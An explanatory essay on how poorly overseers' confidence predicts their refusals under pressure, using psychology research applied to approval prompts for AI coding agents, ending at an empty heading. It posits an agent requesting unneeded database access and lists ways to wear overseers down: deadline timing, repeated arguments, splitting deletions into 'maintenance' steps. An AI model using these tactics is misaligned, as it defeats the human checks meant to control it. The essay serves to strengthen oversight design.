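# How well overseers' resolve predicts what they do under adversarial pressure

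## What an overseer's resolve is, and how its predictive value is measured

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own by running commands, editing files and operating other software. They can do damage, so developers commonly require them to stop at certain points until a person lets them continue. This check protects people only if that person refuses when she should. She may be quite sure that she would, in which case the safeguard depends partly on her certainty.

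Suppose an engineer supervises a coding agent. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that keeps its mistakes from spreading, and must ask her before accessing anything outside it. A week ago, a colleague asked her what she would do if the agent requested access its task did not need, and she said without hesitation that she would refuse. This afternoon the agent, whose task is to fix a failing test, asks for write access to the live customer database. The release is due tonight, and the agent's explanation is long and plausible.

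Agents routinely request wider access. The coding agents Gemini CLI and Codex prompt the user to approve specific extensions of access, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems with some form of approval while the agent runs. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, and 76.6% said they check more carefully when the agent asks to write, delete or raise its own privileges. Both figures are self-reported. The paper also cites a report that users of Claude Code, another coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. That rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most of the prompts may be legitimate.

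### The overseer and her resolve

An overseer is a person with the authority to approve, refuse, correct or stop what an AI system does. The engineer is an overseer even if nobody gave her that title. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the distinction between user and overseer blurs when agents ask their users for approval. As a result, the person who judges a request is often the person who wants the job finished.

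Under a human-in-the-loop safeguard, a consequential AI action goes ahead only if an overseer approves it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares her role to a gate, because the process produces no decision without her. An overseer on the loop has a switch instead, since the system acts by default and she can veto or alter what it does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) also describes a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. An overseer in the loop who gives in to pressure has to approve the action, whereas one on the loop only has to do nothing.

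Approval steps can also fail for reasons unrelated to resolve. Darapaneni and colleagues note that requiring approval for every decision leads to rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions, and an overseer who never read a request has not had their resolve tested by it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing, deciding and intervening. In its medical example, a radiologist notices that an AI tool's output is wrong, concludes that the error puts a patient at risk, decides to override it and changes the report. Resolve matters mainly for deciding and intervening, although a skilled persuader may also try to influence the assessment.

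Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) gives four conditions for an overseer to be effective. She needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, fitting intentions, and self-control, meaning the ability to decide on any course open to her and follow it through. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) adds that her motivation has to last, since the work can be monotonous. An organisation that asks an overseer whether she would refuse an improper request learns something about her intentions but much less about her self-control.

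Resolve is a firm, confident intention to refuse a certain kind of request, held before anyone applies pressure. A self-prediction is a person's estimate of how she will act in a described future situation. In conversation, people don't distinguish the two. "I will refuse" expresses a plan, which the speaker may sincerely hold and still not carry out, while "there is a 99% chance that I will refuse" is a forecast that observers can check against what happens.

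Adversarial pressure is a deliberate effort by another party, human or AI, to get the overseer to break the rule she means to keep. An agent that keeps producing new arguments after each refusal is applying adversarial pressure. So is an attacker who holds back a request until a deadline is close, although a deadline alone is not adversarial pressure. Pressure may also change the overseer's state. Psychologists call a person's state cold when she is calm and hot when she is under the influence of a strong feeling or drive, such as fear, embarrassment, craving or attachment. Overseers usually give their assurances in a cold state and may have to make the decision in a hot one. People in either state tend to misjudge how they would choose in the other, which is called the hot-cold empathy gap.

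### Level error and discrimination

The claim that resolve predicts little covers two failures. One is level error, the gap between the average predicted rate of refusal and the actual rate. The other is poor discrimination, meaning that differences in people's confidence do little to separate those who will hold out from those who will not.

To see how to calculate each, suppose 100 overseers estimate their chance of refusing an improper request. Half say 99% and half say 91%, and all of them then face the same pressure.

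| Stated chance of refusing | Overseers | Refused | Yielded | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | 31 | 19 | 62% |
| 91% | 50 | 29 | 21 | 58% |
| All (average 95%) | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The average forecast was 95% and the actual rate was 60%, so the level error is 35 percentage points. Discrimination is also poor. Of the more confident half, 62% refused, compared with 58% of the less confident half, a difference of two people. The correlation between confidence and refusal is about 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If one overseer who refused and one who yielded are picked at random, the refuser is the more confident of the two about 52% of the time, with ties decided by a coin toss.

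Either failure can occur without the other. If 49 of the 50 overseers who said 99% had refused, and only 11 of the 50 who said 91%, the total would still be 60 and the level error still 35 points. But confidence would predict refusal very well, and a manager could staff the gate with people who say 99%. If instead all 100 had said 60% and 60 of them had refused, the level error would be zero, but nobody could tell from the forecasts who would give way.

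A manager who knows the size of a level error can correct for it. If 100 overseers each say they are 95% sure they will hold firm, she can treat that as 60% and plan for 40 of them to yield. She can't correct for poor discrimination this way, because she can't use their stated confidence to work out which 40 will yield.

Studies of ordinary conduct, where nobody is trying to break the person's intention, have found large level errors together with fair discrimination. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reviews several from the psychologist David Dunning's own laboratory. In one, 90% of the eligible students in a large class said they would vote in a coming presidential election and 61% did, a level error of 29 points. In one of the laboratory's voting studies, the correlation between forecast and act was 0.51, far above the 0.04 of the invented example. Fellow students who had read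 five pieces of information about each person's view of the election predicted almost as well, at 0.48. The voters' forecasts were therefore informative, but hardly more so than predictions an outsider could make from a short questionnaire.

A level error measured in one setting may also be a poor guide to another. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, matched 29,403 pre-election interviews to public voting records. Before the 2008 American presidential election, 13.3% of the people who called themselves almost certain to vote did not. Before a 2009 state election in New Jersey, 54.2% of those who said they would vote did not, so a correction based on the 2008 figure would have been far too small. The 2008 figure comes from five surveys and the New Jersey figure from one, which reached a different kind of voter and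 worded the question differently, so the change of election may not explain the whole difference.

### When nearly everyone is confident

The overseers in the invented example gave answers only eight points apart. Even if the refusal rate rose one point for each extra point of confidence, the two halves would differ by just eight points, a gap that chance alone can easily produce between groups of 50. Statisticians call this range restriction. When nearly everybody gives about the same answer, the answers can't be used to tell people apart, though they might work quite well in a more varied group. Suppose we add 50 hesitant overseers who put their chance of refusing at 50%, and 10 of them refuse. Confidence now separates the confident overseers, who refuse 60% of the time, from the hesitant ones, who refuse 20% of the time, even though nothing about the original 100 has changed.

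The 2008 voting data show the same thing on a large scale. Of the 11,025 respondents whom Rogers and Aida matched to voting records for that election, 9,272 (84%) gave the top answer, "almost certain". Of these, 86.7% voted, compared with 74.4% of those who said "probably" and 54.7% of those who did not expect to vote. The 32-point gap between the top and bottom answers is substantial, but only 201 people gave the bottom answer. A statistical model based on self-prediction, with age and gender taken into account, explained 4.0% of the variation in who voted, while the same kind of model based on past voting explained 10.8%. Turnout was 75.7% among people who did not expect to vote but had voted in both of the previous two general elections, although there were only 70 of them. It was 64.8% among people who were almost certain they would vote but had voted in neither.

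Range restriction is a reason for caution about the thesis, because a weak correlation among very confident people does not prove that confidence is worthless as a predictor. But this is little help to an organisation running an approval step. Few employers would give the job to somebody who expects to give in, so the overseers are likely to all say they are 99% sure they will hold firm, which makes their answers of little use for telling them apart.

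### Comparing groups and following individuals

Most studies in this literature measure level error by asking one group of people what they would do in a situation, putting a similar group in that situation, and comparing the averages. In one such experiment that Dunning recounts, students imagined a research assistant spilling a box of jigsaw pieces. They put their own chance of helping at roughly 90%, whether they pictured themselves alone or in a group of three. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% of the people who were alone helped, and 23% of those in groups, so the level errors were about 40 and 67 points. This between-group design cannot measure discrimination, because it does not pair each person's forecast with that person's own act. It therefore cannot show whether the students who were surest they would help would also have been the most likely to do so.

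Far fewer studies record both a person's forecast and what that same person later does. This within-person design can measure both failures, but it takes longer, and asking for the forecast can change the behaviour. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) reviews experiments on this effect, beginning with three by Steven Sherman, who described errors of prediction as self-erasing. In one of Sherman's experiments, people were asked to write an essay arguing against their own opinion. This is close to the overseer's case because the respectable course was to refuse. Among people who had made no forecast, 67% agreed. In a second group, 29% predicted that they would agree, and 33% later did.

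The second group's predictions miss the behavior of people who made no forecast by 38 points. A researcher who followed only the second group would find a level error of 4 points and conclude that people know themselves very well. The experiment had only 36 participants, but a later one with 81 students found a similar pattern for cheating on a take-home quiz. Among students who had made no forecast, 29% resisted the temptation. In the other group, 59% predicted that they would resist and 51% did.

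Effects that large are not typical. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 tests and found a small average shift of 0.24 standard deviations. The shift was larger for easy or socially desirable behaviour and smaller for risky behaviour. Within-person studies therefore remain usable, with some allowance for the effect of asking. An overseer who has told her employer that she would refuse has made a forecast, but the people whose behaviour is recorded in between-group studies usually have not. The level errors in those studies may therefore somewhat overstate hers.

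### What would count against the thesis

The strongest evidence against the thesis would come from a within-person study of people whose confidence varied widely. Researchers would record each person's forecast before any pressure began, put everyone under the same pressure, and find that the confident held out clearly more often than the hesitant. If 45 of 50 confident overseers refused and only 15 of 50 hesitant ones did, an organisation would have good reason to consider confidence when choosing people for the job. A small level error under strong pressure would also count against the thesis, even if confidence did not predict which overseers held out.

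In the voting records, people who expected to vote did so more often than people who did not expect to. But an overseer may face an opponent who adapts to resistance, unlike the bad weather and long queues that can keep people from voting. A person or an AI system that wants access can try a second argument when the first one fails, or wait until the overseer is tired. A forecast that holds up fairly well against ordinary obstacles may therefore do worse against an adversary.

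## How people predict their own behaviour, and why strong intentions mislead them

The engineer in the earlier example could not observe what she would do when the agent made its request. When her colleague asked, she had to work out an answer on the spot, and the most readily available evidence was how strongly she intended to refuse.

### From an intention to a forecast

In 2006 the psychologists Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed that people generally base their first estimate of what they will do on how strongly they intend to do it. Whether someone will refuse a request depends on circumstances they cannot yet know, so they tend to answer the easier question of how firmly they intend to refuse. They may also imagine the event, though only in outline. The engineer pictures an improper request and herself declining it, but not the release due that night or the agent's third explanation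 after she has turned down two. If an obstacle occurs to her, she may lower her estimate a little, but it still mostly reflects how determined she feels.

People tend to base predictions of their own behaviour on their plans. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked people when they would finish various tasks and found their estimates too optimistic. People focused on how the plan would succeed and set aside their experience of similar tasks, often by finding reasons why it did not apply. They did not underestimate how long other people would take.

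Koehler and Poon tested their proposal on students about two weeks before a blood donation clinic came to campus. The students' forecasts closely tracked the strength of their intentions, but the donation rate rose much less steeply with intention strength, and only 20% gave blood. In another experiment, people estimated their chance of taking part in a web survey for a student's research project. Those who had read that their help was crucial formed stronger intentions and made higher forecasts than those who had read that it was merely useful, but the two groups took part in about the same numbers. A reminder just before the survey opened made a substantial difference to whether people took part, but they hardly allowed for it in their forecasts. *Great Expectations*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, later found likewise that participants typically benefited from a reminder but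 were unwilling to pay for one.

### Thinking about obstacles does not help much

If the engineer is overconfident because she has overlooked the obstacles, making her think about them should correct her prediction. Poon, Koehler and Buehler tried this in two field studies published in 2014, which one of them later summarised in The Conversation, in *The road to failure is paved with good intentions*. In the first, an experimenter stopped shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home or garden project. The 130 shoppers the researchers reached again had put their chance of finishing within 30 days at 92% on average, and 75% of them finished. In the second, 266 people told the researchers by telephone about a household task or leisure activity that they had not yet begun and hoped to complete within three months. They predicted a 67% success rate, but the actual rate was 31%.

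Some participants rated the likely obstacles and competing demands on their time before making a forecast and others did so afterwards, but the order made no reliable difference. Shoppers who rated the obstacles first forecast 89% on average, against 92% for the rest. In the telephone survey, both groups overestimated by 36 points. Older respondents were no more accurate, as those aged 40 and over overestimated by 38 points and younger ones by 33.

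These people's forecasts already took some account of obstacles, and three months later the telephone respondents rated the obstacles as hardly more serious than they had expected. A statistical model that combined the forecasts with the obstacle ratings predicted completion no better than the forecasts alone. People failed to allow for the many events they could not foresee. When many such events can come between an intention and an act, even a strong intention should raise the forecast only modestly, but people let it raise theirs a great deal. In the telephone survey, respondents with stronger intentions overestimated their chances of completion by more.

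In a third study, students rated how far each of eight specific factors, such as forgetting the date or fear of needles, might stop them from giving blood, and how far eight others might help. Afterwards they agreed more readily than other students that such things could prevent them from donating, but their forecasts did not change. Each additional point on a nine-point scale of intention still went with about 11 more percentage points of predicted likelihood. The researchers did not check who gave blood, so the study concerns only how people arrive at their forecasts. It suggests that an overseer could attend a briefing on manipulation, agree that the tactics work, and still say she is 99% sure she would refuse.

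In the same data, shoppers' confidence also helped predict who would finish, even though most of them put their chance at 100%. Of the 87 who did so, 74 (85%) finished, compared with 24 of the 43 (56%) who gave a lower figure. Those who were certain were still overconfident. Forecasts predicted completion somewhat better than ratings of intention did, which means that people were drawing on more than their determination when they made them.

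### Why forecasts about other people are better

People typically believe that they are more likely than their peers to act generously. *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) tested whether they overrate themselves or underrate others by comparing their predictions about themselves and their peers with what people did. The table gives results that Dunning reports from this research and related studies. The game in the second row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or gain by betraying the other.

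| Behaviour | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Helping with a spill, alone | about 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Helping with a spill, in a group | about 90% | 50% | 23% |

In every row, people overestimated how well others would behave, but they overestimated themselves even more. Their forecasts about others were too high by only three points in the game but by 27 points for helping in a group.

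The last two rows also show that the students understood how the presence of other people affects helping. They expected it to reduce helping among their peers by 22 points, and it reduced actual helping by 27, but they expected no reduction in their own helping. *Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two more tests from the same research by Emily Balcetis and Dunning. Students put in a bad mood by a dull video gave 23% less to charity, and students who could mark their own quiz anonymously cheated more. Other students, who only made forecasts, predicted both effects in their peers, though they underestimated them, and thought that neither would affect their own behaviour.

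People know that crowds, moods and temptations influence behaviour, but they treat their own behaviour as the product of character and will, a mistake Dunning calls misguided exceptionalism. In a study of household budgeting by Koehler and two colleagues, participants considered a service that offered savings tips and monitored their spending. They thought that their success depended on how much they wanted to save and that the service would make almost no difference. People judging its effect on others expected it to raise the chance of meeting a budget by 17%. When the researchers assigned the service at random, it raised the chance by about 11%.

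People give less weight to past conduct when predicting their own behaviour than when predicting someone else's. In research by Erik Helzer and Dunning, students predicting their own exam results relied heavily on the score they were aiming for. When predicting another student's result, they relied more on that student's past scores, which were the better guide. *The better than my average effect* found that students based forecasts of their own final exam mostly on their highest score so far, and forecasts of someone else's on that person's average. People are keenly aware of their own aims, but observers can see almost nothing of them, so observers rely on the person's record and on the base rate, meaning how often people in general do the thing in question.

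If nobody has ever seriously tried to talk an overseer into an improper approval, her years of uneventful service are evidence only of how she handles ordinary requests. She could still estimate the base rate, which is how many people in her position would give way. The studies above suggest that this estimate, though probably still too hopeful, would be more accurate than her prediction about herself.

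Some of this error may be cultural. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) compared people from societies that stress independence with people from societies that stress social obligation. At a summer school in Mallorca, children predicted how many sweets they would give away, and a week later they had the chance to give them. Those from more individualist countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist ones such as Spain gave about as many. The percentages in the table may therefore not hold across cultures. They may also not apply to overseers, because most come from American students deciding on small favours, whereas refusing requests is part of an overseer's job.

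### How closely conduct follows intention

Intentions still help predict behaviour. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites a synthesis of 422 studies with an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intended and what they later did. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.42 across 465 studies, and *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) reports 0.41 for exercise alone. Few psychological measures predict behaviour as well, but a correlation of 0.42 leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Part of that correlation also arises because people intend to keep doing what they already do. When Conner and Norman took past behaviour into account, it fell to 0.22.

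Correlations cannot show whether strengthening an intention changes what people do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, reviewed 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had significantly strengthened people's intentions. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. Even this may overstate the effect of intentions. Conner and Norman point to 15 other experiments in the same review whose treatments barely changed intentions (by 0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. Some of the effect must have come from something other than intentions, such as people's greater confidence in their ability to act.

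Most of the gap between intention and behaviour comes from people who mean to do something and don't, since people who do not intend to act seldom do. Meta-analyses cited in *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* suggest that about half of those who intend to adopt a healthy behaviour fail to follow through. This asymmetry gives little reason to expect that an overseer who intends to refrain will do so, because we can learn little about resisting requests from studies of habits like exercise. People fail to exercise because they forget, put it off or run out of time, none of which would lead an overseer to approve a database request. An overseer breaks her resolve by doing something she meant not to do, usually because somebody has asked her to.

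Comparing different behaviours, Webb and Sheeran found that a change in intention had less effect on conduct when people had little control over the behaviour, when it was risky rather than healthy, and when they performed it often enough in a stable setting to form a habit. Conner and Norman explain the weaker effect on risky behaviour by noting that people often engage in it in response to company and circumstances, without having decided to. An overseer who clicks "approve" on dozens of legitimate prompts a day is working in conditions that produce habits. Her intention to refuse the rare bad one may be sincere and still have little effect on what she clicks.

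Among people who all intend to act, those with stronger intentions are somewhat more likely to do so. *From Intention to Enactment* followed Chinese undergraduates who meant to exercise regularly. More than a third did not report doing so at follow-up, and those who did had started with stronger intentions, as well as firmer plans and habits. Sheeran and Webb conclude that the stability of an intention over time is a better sign than its certainty that a person will act on it, and they report that stable intentions are also more resistant to attack. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 among people whose intentions fluctuated. An employer can't learn how stable an overseer's intention is by asking her once how sure she is.

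### What an opponent changes

The correlations above come almost entirely from settings where nobody was working against the person's intention. They may not hold when an opponent wants the person to give a particular approval.

An adversary can choose the circumstances in which an overseer has to act. Koehler and Poon's reminder changed what people did while leaving their forecasts almost unchanged, and an adversary could use the same fact to make people less likely to do what they intend. Suppose an agent's request reaches an engineer at six in the evening, when approving it takes one click and refusing it requires a written explanation and a new plan for the release. Her intention to refuse improper requests is as strong as it was last week, and she would give the same forecast if asked, but acting on that intention is now harder.

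He can also try to change the engineer's intention. Intentions predict conduct as long as they last, but he may persuade her that this request is an exception to her rule, or that she never had this kind of request in mind. She can then approve it without feeling that she is breaking her rule, and her conduct may match her intention at that moment.

An adversary can also try more than once. Suppose an overseer has a 99% chance of refusing any single attempt, and the attempts are independent. She will refuse all of 20 attempts 82% of the time, and all of 100 attempts 37% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because five refusals may make the sixth easier or may wear her down. Still, an accurate self-prediction can mislead, because an overseer who says 99% is probably thinking of a single request, while her employer may take the figure to cover the whole year.

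### When people behave better than they predicted

People also sometimes behave better than they predict. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave University of Toronto students 15 tedious sums and offered them $5 for getting at least 10 right. The students were told that a software fault would display the answer whenever they pressed the space bar, and they believed nobody could tell whether they had. Other students saw the same problems one at a time and said for each whether they would look at the answer. On average, they predicted they would cheat on 4.82 of the 15 problems, while the students who did the sums cheated on 0.96.

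The comparison of conduct with forecasts rests on only about 39 people, but a larger pilot study found a difference of similar size, so the result is hard to dismiss. Teper's forecasters were willing to tell an experimenter that they would cheat on about a third of a test. This also answers the objection to the research on generosity that people predict good conduct to look good to the experimenter, without believing what they say.

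Teper's explanation is that a real temptation produces feelings that an imagined one does not. Physical measurements of the students partly supported this. Those with a real chance to cheat showed stronger bodily reactions than the forecasters, and students with greater arousal tended to cheat less. Two of the measures, sweating and the way heart rhythm varies with breathing, together statistically accounted for much of the gap between predicted and actual cheating. Sweating is the weaker evidence because it did not account for the gap by itself. It also did not differ reliably between students who could cheat and those who did the sums with no opportunity to, so the effort of arithmetic may have contributed to it.

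On this account, both kinds of error arise because people making a calm forecast leave out the emotion they will feel in the moment. Whether they then behave better or worse than they predicted depends on which way that emotion pushes them. Teper suggests that feelings strengthened moral behaviour in this experiment and may undermine it in situations where people overestimate themselves. This remains a conjecture, because the experiment did not vary the emotion. But some explanation of this kind is needed, because people's forecasts about cheating on a test can be wrong in either direction. In the take-home quiz experiment described earlier, students overestimated their own honesty.

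Other features of Teper's test also favoured honesty. The prize was small, and students could win it by doing the sums. To cheat, they had to press a key for one problem after another. Nobody encouraged them to cheat or offered them an excuse.

An overseer may sometimes be in a similar position. If an agent asks to delete a company's only backups, the fear of causing a disaster could make her refuse more firmly than she predicted, and in that case her organisation would be wrong to discount her assurance. The reversal is most likely when the harm is obvious, the decision is plainly hers and nobody is giving her reasons to go ahead. An opponent who understands this will try not to alarm her. He will split the deletion into routine steps, call it maintenance, or mention that another team has already approved it.

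## How arousal changes choices that people made calmly

The engineer was calm when she told her colleague that she would refuse, and nobody was asking her for anything. By the time the agent requests access to the customer database, she may be tired, rushed or afraid of delaying the release. Researchers have studied such changes mainly through hunger, craving, pain and sexual arousal. Their findings help explain how a sincere forecast can be wrong, though applying them to someone approving requests at a screen takes care.

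### What strong feelings do to a choice

Much of this research builds on *Out of Control* (1996), in which the economist George Loewenstein groups hunger, thirst, pain, craving, sexual desire and the emotions as visceral factors. Each feels pleasant or, more often, unpleasant, and changes how much a person wants particular things. Hunger, for example, feels bad and makes food more attractive.

When these feelings are mild, people handle them sensibly. Someone who is slightly sleepy goes home early. As a feeling grows stronger, people focus mostly on relieving it immediately and care less about their other goals and about other people. At the extreme, they hardly make a decision at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel. At intermediate levels, people often know that they are acting against their own interests. An overseer in this state could approve a request that she still believes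 she should refuse, which is different from being persuaded that the request is legitimate.

Loewenstein also claims that people give too little weight to feelings they do not have at the moment, so the hot-cold empathy gap runs in both directions. A calm person underestimates how a strong feeling will change her choices, which makes an overseer's advance assurance unreliable. While the feeling lasts, she underestimates how differently she will see things once it passes, so an overseer under pressure may not realise that she will later regret giving her approval.

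Loewenstein cites a study in which Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during labour. A majority said they would rather do without it, but most reversed their decision after the pain began, and nobody did so before labour started. Loewenstein argues that if people simply gave extra weight to whatever was about to happen, some of the women would have wavered as the day approached. Women who had given birth before changed their minds too. The study shows people failing to predict their own decision about something they cared about and, in some cases, had already been through. It is not evidence of weak character, because their later choice may have been the wiser one.

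### A formula for the error

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, put the idea into mathematical form. Utility is the economists' term for how much a person values an outcome. On their account, people correctly foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how far, so a forecast lies somewhere between what they will want and what they want now:

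predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

The number α, which runs from 0 to 1, measures the bias. At 0 the forecast is correct, and at 1 the person assumes her future tastes will match her present ones.

Suppose that yielding to an improper request is worth −10 to an overseer when she is calm and +6 when she is under pressure, and that refusing is always worth 0. If α is 0.5, she forecasts while calm that yielding under pressure will be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2, so she expects to refuse. When the pressure comes, yielding is worth +6, so she yields. She could truthfully have told her employer that she had taken the pressure into account, because anticipating it had raised her forecast from −10 to −2.

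With these figures, she will be wrong whenever pressure makes yielding worth between 0 and +10. Below 0 she refuses, as she predicted. Above +10 her forecast is positive too, so she correctly expects to give in. The model thus implies that people foresee their response to overwhelming pressure, such as a threat to their lives, but misjudge their response to pressure that is only just strong enough to make them yield.

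The same formula can describe the students in Teper's experiment, who cheated less than they had predicted. Suppose cheating is worth +5 to a student imagining the test and −3 to the same student when feeling the unease of actually cheating. With α at 0.5, the student forecasts a value of +1 and expects to cheat, but doesn't because the value during the test is −3.

The model assumes that the person knows what state she will be in. If an overseer has never considered that the request might reach her when she is exhausted, her forecast will be worse than the formula suggests, because she will base it entirely on how she feels about yielding when rested.

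An experiment on office workers fits the formula well. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) had them choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Some chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and others just after lunch. The snack would arrive at one of the same two times of day. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

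| State when choosing | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

Workers who had just eaten knew that hunger would change what they wanted. 56% of them chose the unhealthy snack for an afternoon when they would be hungry, and only 26% chose it for after lunch. But among workers who were already hungry, 78% chose it for a hungry afternoon. If that is what hungry people really want, the full workers had allowed for 30 of the 52 points by which hunger changes the choice. Treating the percentages as utilities, which is only a rough guide, gives an α of about 0.4 for full people imagining hunger and about 0.3 for hungry people imagining being full. The workers misjudged the effect of hunger even though being hungry in the late afternoon is a familiar experience.

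### Sexual arousal and stated intentions

In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) asked 35 male students at the University of California, Berkeley, about their sexual choices. The men answered in private on a laptop. In the aroused sessions, they masturbated while looking at erotic photographs and could answer only while they rated their arousal at 75 or more out of 100. Twenty-four men answered both when aroused and when not, at least a day apart.

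One question was whether the men would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they did not know. On a scale from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes", their average answer was 88 when they were calm and 69 when they were aroused. The average fell from 86 to 60 when the question was whether they would use one even if they feared that the woman might change her mind while they went to get it. Their answers to factual questions about pregnancy and infection hardly changed. The men apparently still knew the risks when aroused but gave them less weight against what they wanted. If pressure works the same way, an overseer could correctly explain why an approval is dangerous and then grant it.

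The experiment compares the intentions the men stated when calm with those they stated when aroused, because nobody observed what they did with a partner. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the answers given while aroused were better predictions but acknowledge that they cannot tell. Arousal might also have made the men franker without changing what they would do, although answers shifted about as much on questions that were not very embarrassing. Critics have challenged the data in Ariely's other work, but this experiment used a different dataset, and other researchers have run their own tests of the arousal effect.

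Imhoff and Schmidt (2014), in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, ran two laboratory experiments, with 84 and 86 participants. Men and women listened to erotic or neutral stories and then estimated how likely they were to do various uninhibited things. The erotic stories raised men's estimates for sexual behaviour, as in the earlier work, and had a similar effect on women's. They did not change estimates for non-sexual behaviour.

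Crosby, Buss and colleagues (2021), in *Sex, sexual arousal, and sexual decision making*, showed 140 men and women a film of either a couple having sex or nature scenes. The choice of film had no effect on how willing viewers were to take part in risky sexual behaviour. Those who felt more aroused by the erotic film were more willing to take part in some of the behaviours, but arousal may not be the cause, since people who are easily aroused may differ from others in other ways. The result does not directly contradict the condom findings, because Crosby and colleagues did not ask the same questions about condoms, and they cite two other studies in which arousal lowered people's intentions to use them. They also point out that their film raised arousal only to about the middle of the scale, well below the level Ariely and Loewenstein required. Large changes may require strong feelings, in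 which case mild stress might have little effect on an overseer's judgment.

### Smokers' forecasts and their later cravings

*Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (Sayette et al., 2008) compared smokers' predictions with how they felt when the moment came. Its 98 participants all smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and had no interest in quitting, according to Cancer Research UK's *Smokers underestimate nicotine cravings* (2008). Two groups predicted how much they would value smoking in a later session, when they would be craving a cigarette. One group made its prediction while craving, after 12 hours without smoking, and the other while craving was low.

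Smokers who made their forecast with little craving valued smoking more in the later session than they had predicted. Those who were craving when they made the forecast did not make this mistake. A third group made no forecast and attended only a high-craving session, a useful precaution because asking people for a prediction can change what they do. The participants were regular smokers who must have felt cravings many times, yet those who had spent an hour with little craving still underestimated the next one.

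Someone can value a cigarette more highly without breaking a resolution. *Thinking about Feeling* (Nordgren, 2007) describes a study in which Lynch and Bonnie asked high-school students who smoked whether they would still be smoking in five years, then followed what they did. Among those who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15% expected to be smoking, and 43% were. Among those who smoked a pack a day, 30% expected to be, and more than 70% were. The forecasts were too low by 28 and at least 40 percentage points, respectively. They did distinguish between the two groups, since the lighter smokers were more optimistic and more of them stopped. Underestimated craving is a natural explanation for the errors, but a light smoker may also become a heavy one over five years, so the errors may partly reflect a change in the addiction itself.

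### Why experience does not correct the error

An overseer who has been through a few difficult nights may still misjudge how they affect her, because her memory of them depends on how she feels when she looks back. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, Nordgren and colleagues (2006) found that tired people attributed past behaviour mainly to bodily states such as fatigue, whereas rested people underestimated the influence of those states and preferred other explanations. Participants showed this bias when explaining both their own behaviour and other people's, and they could not correct for it when the researchers told them to.

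Organisations usually review incidents when everyone is rested. An overseer who approved a bad request at three in the morning may decide afterwards that she was careless, or that the agent's explanation was unusually good, and go on believing that she would refuse next time. Ariely and Loewenstein's data are consistent with this. Twelve of their participants answered the questions calm, then aroused, then calm again, and their second set of calm answers was no different from the first. Twelve people are too few to rule out a small change, but there was no sign that they had learned how arousal affected their answers.

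Feedback that costs people money does not necessarily help either. *Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) reviews an experiment in which some participants owned a coffee mug or a similar object and others, acting as buyers' agents, tried to buy it. Owners become attached to such objects and ask for more than the agents expect. Over four rounds, the agents learned to raise their offers. When the researchers then substituted a different object of similar value, the agents' first offers were again far too low. They had learned the price of the first object, but not that owning something makes people ask more for it. A drill that rehearses one kind of emergency might likewise prepare an overseer only for that kind, although bargaining over mugs is very different from approving requests.

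Van Boven and colleagues attribute the persistence of the gap to people's limited ability to observe how their emotions affect them. Strong feelings change what people notice, how they interpret ambiguous facts and what they feel inclined to do. Anger, for example, makes them more certain of their conclusions. An overseer may know she is under stress and still not notice that it has made one reading of the agent's request seem more convincing.

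People tend to underestimate how much their emotions will affect their choices, but other research shows that they also tend to overestimate how strongly an event will make them feel. Van Boven and colleagues see no real conflict between the two findings, because predicting a feeling is a different task from predicting its effect on behavior. An overseer might expect a crisis to upset her more than it will, and yet assume that being upset would not affect her decision.

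### Confidence and exposure to temptation

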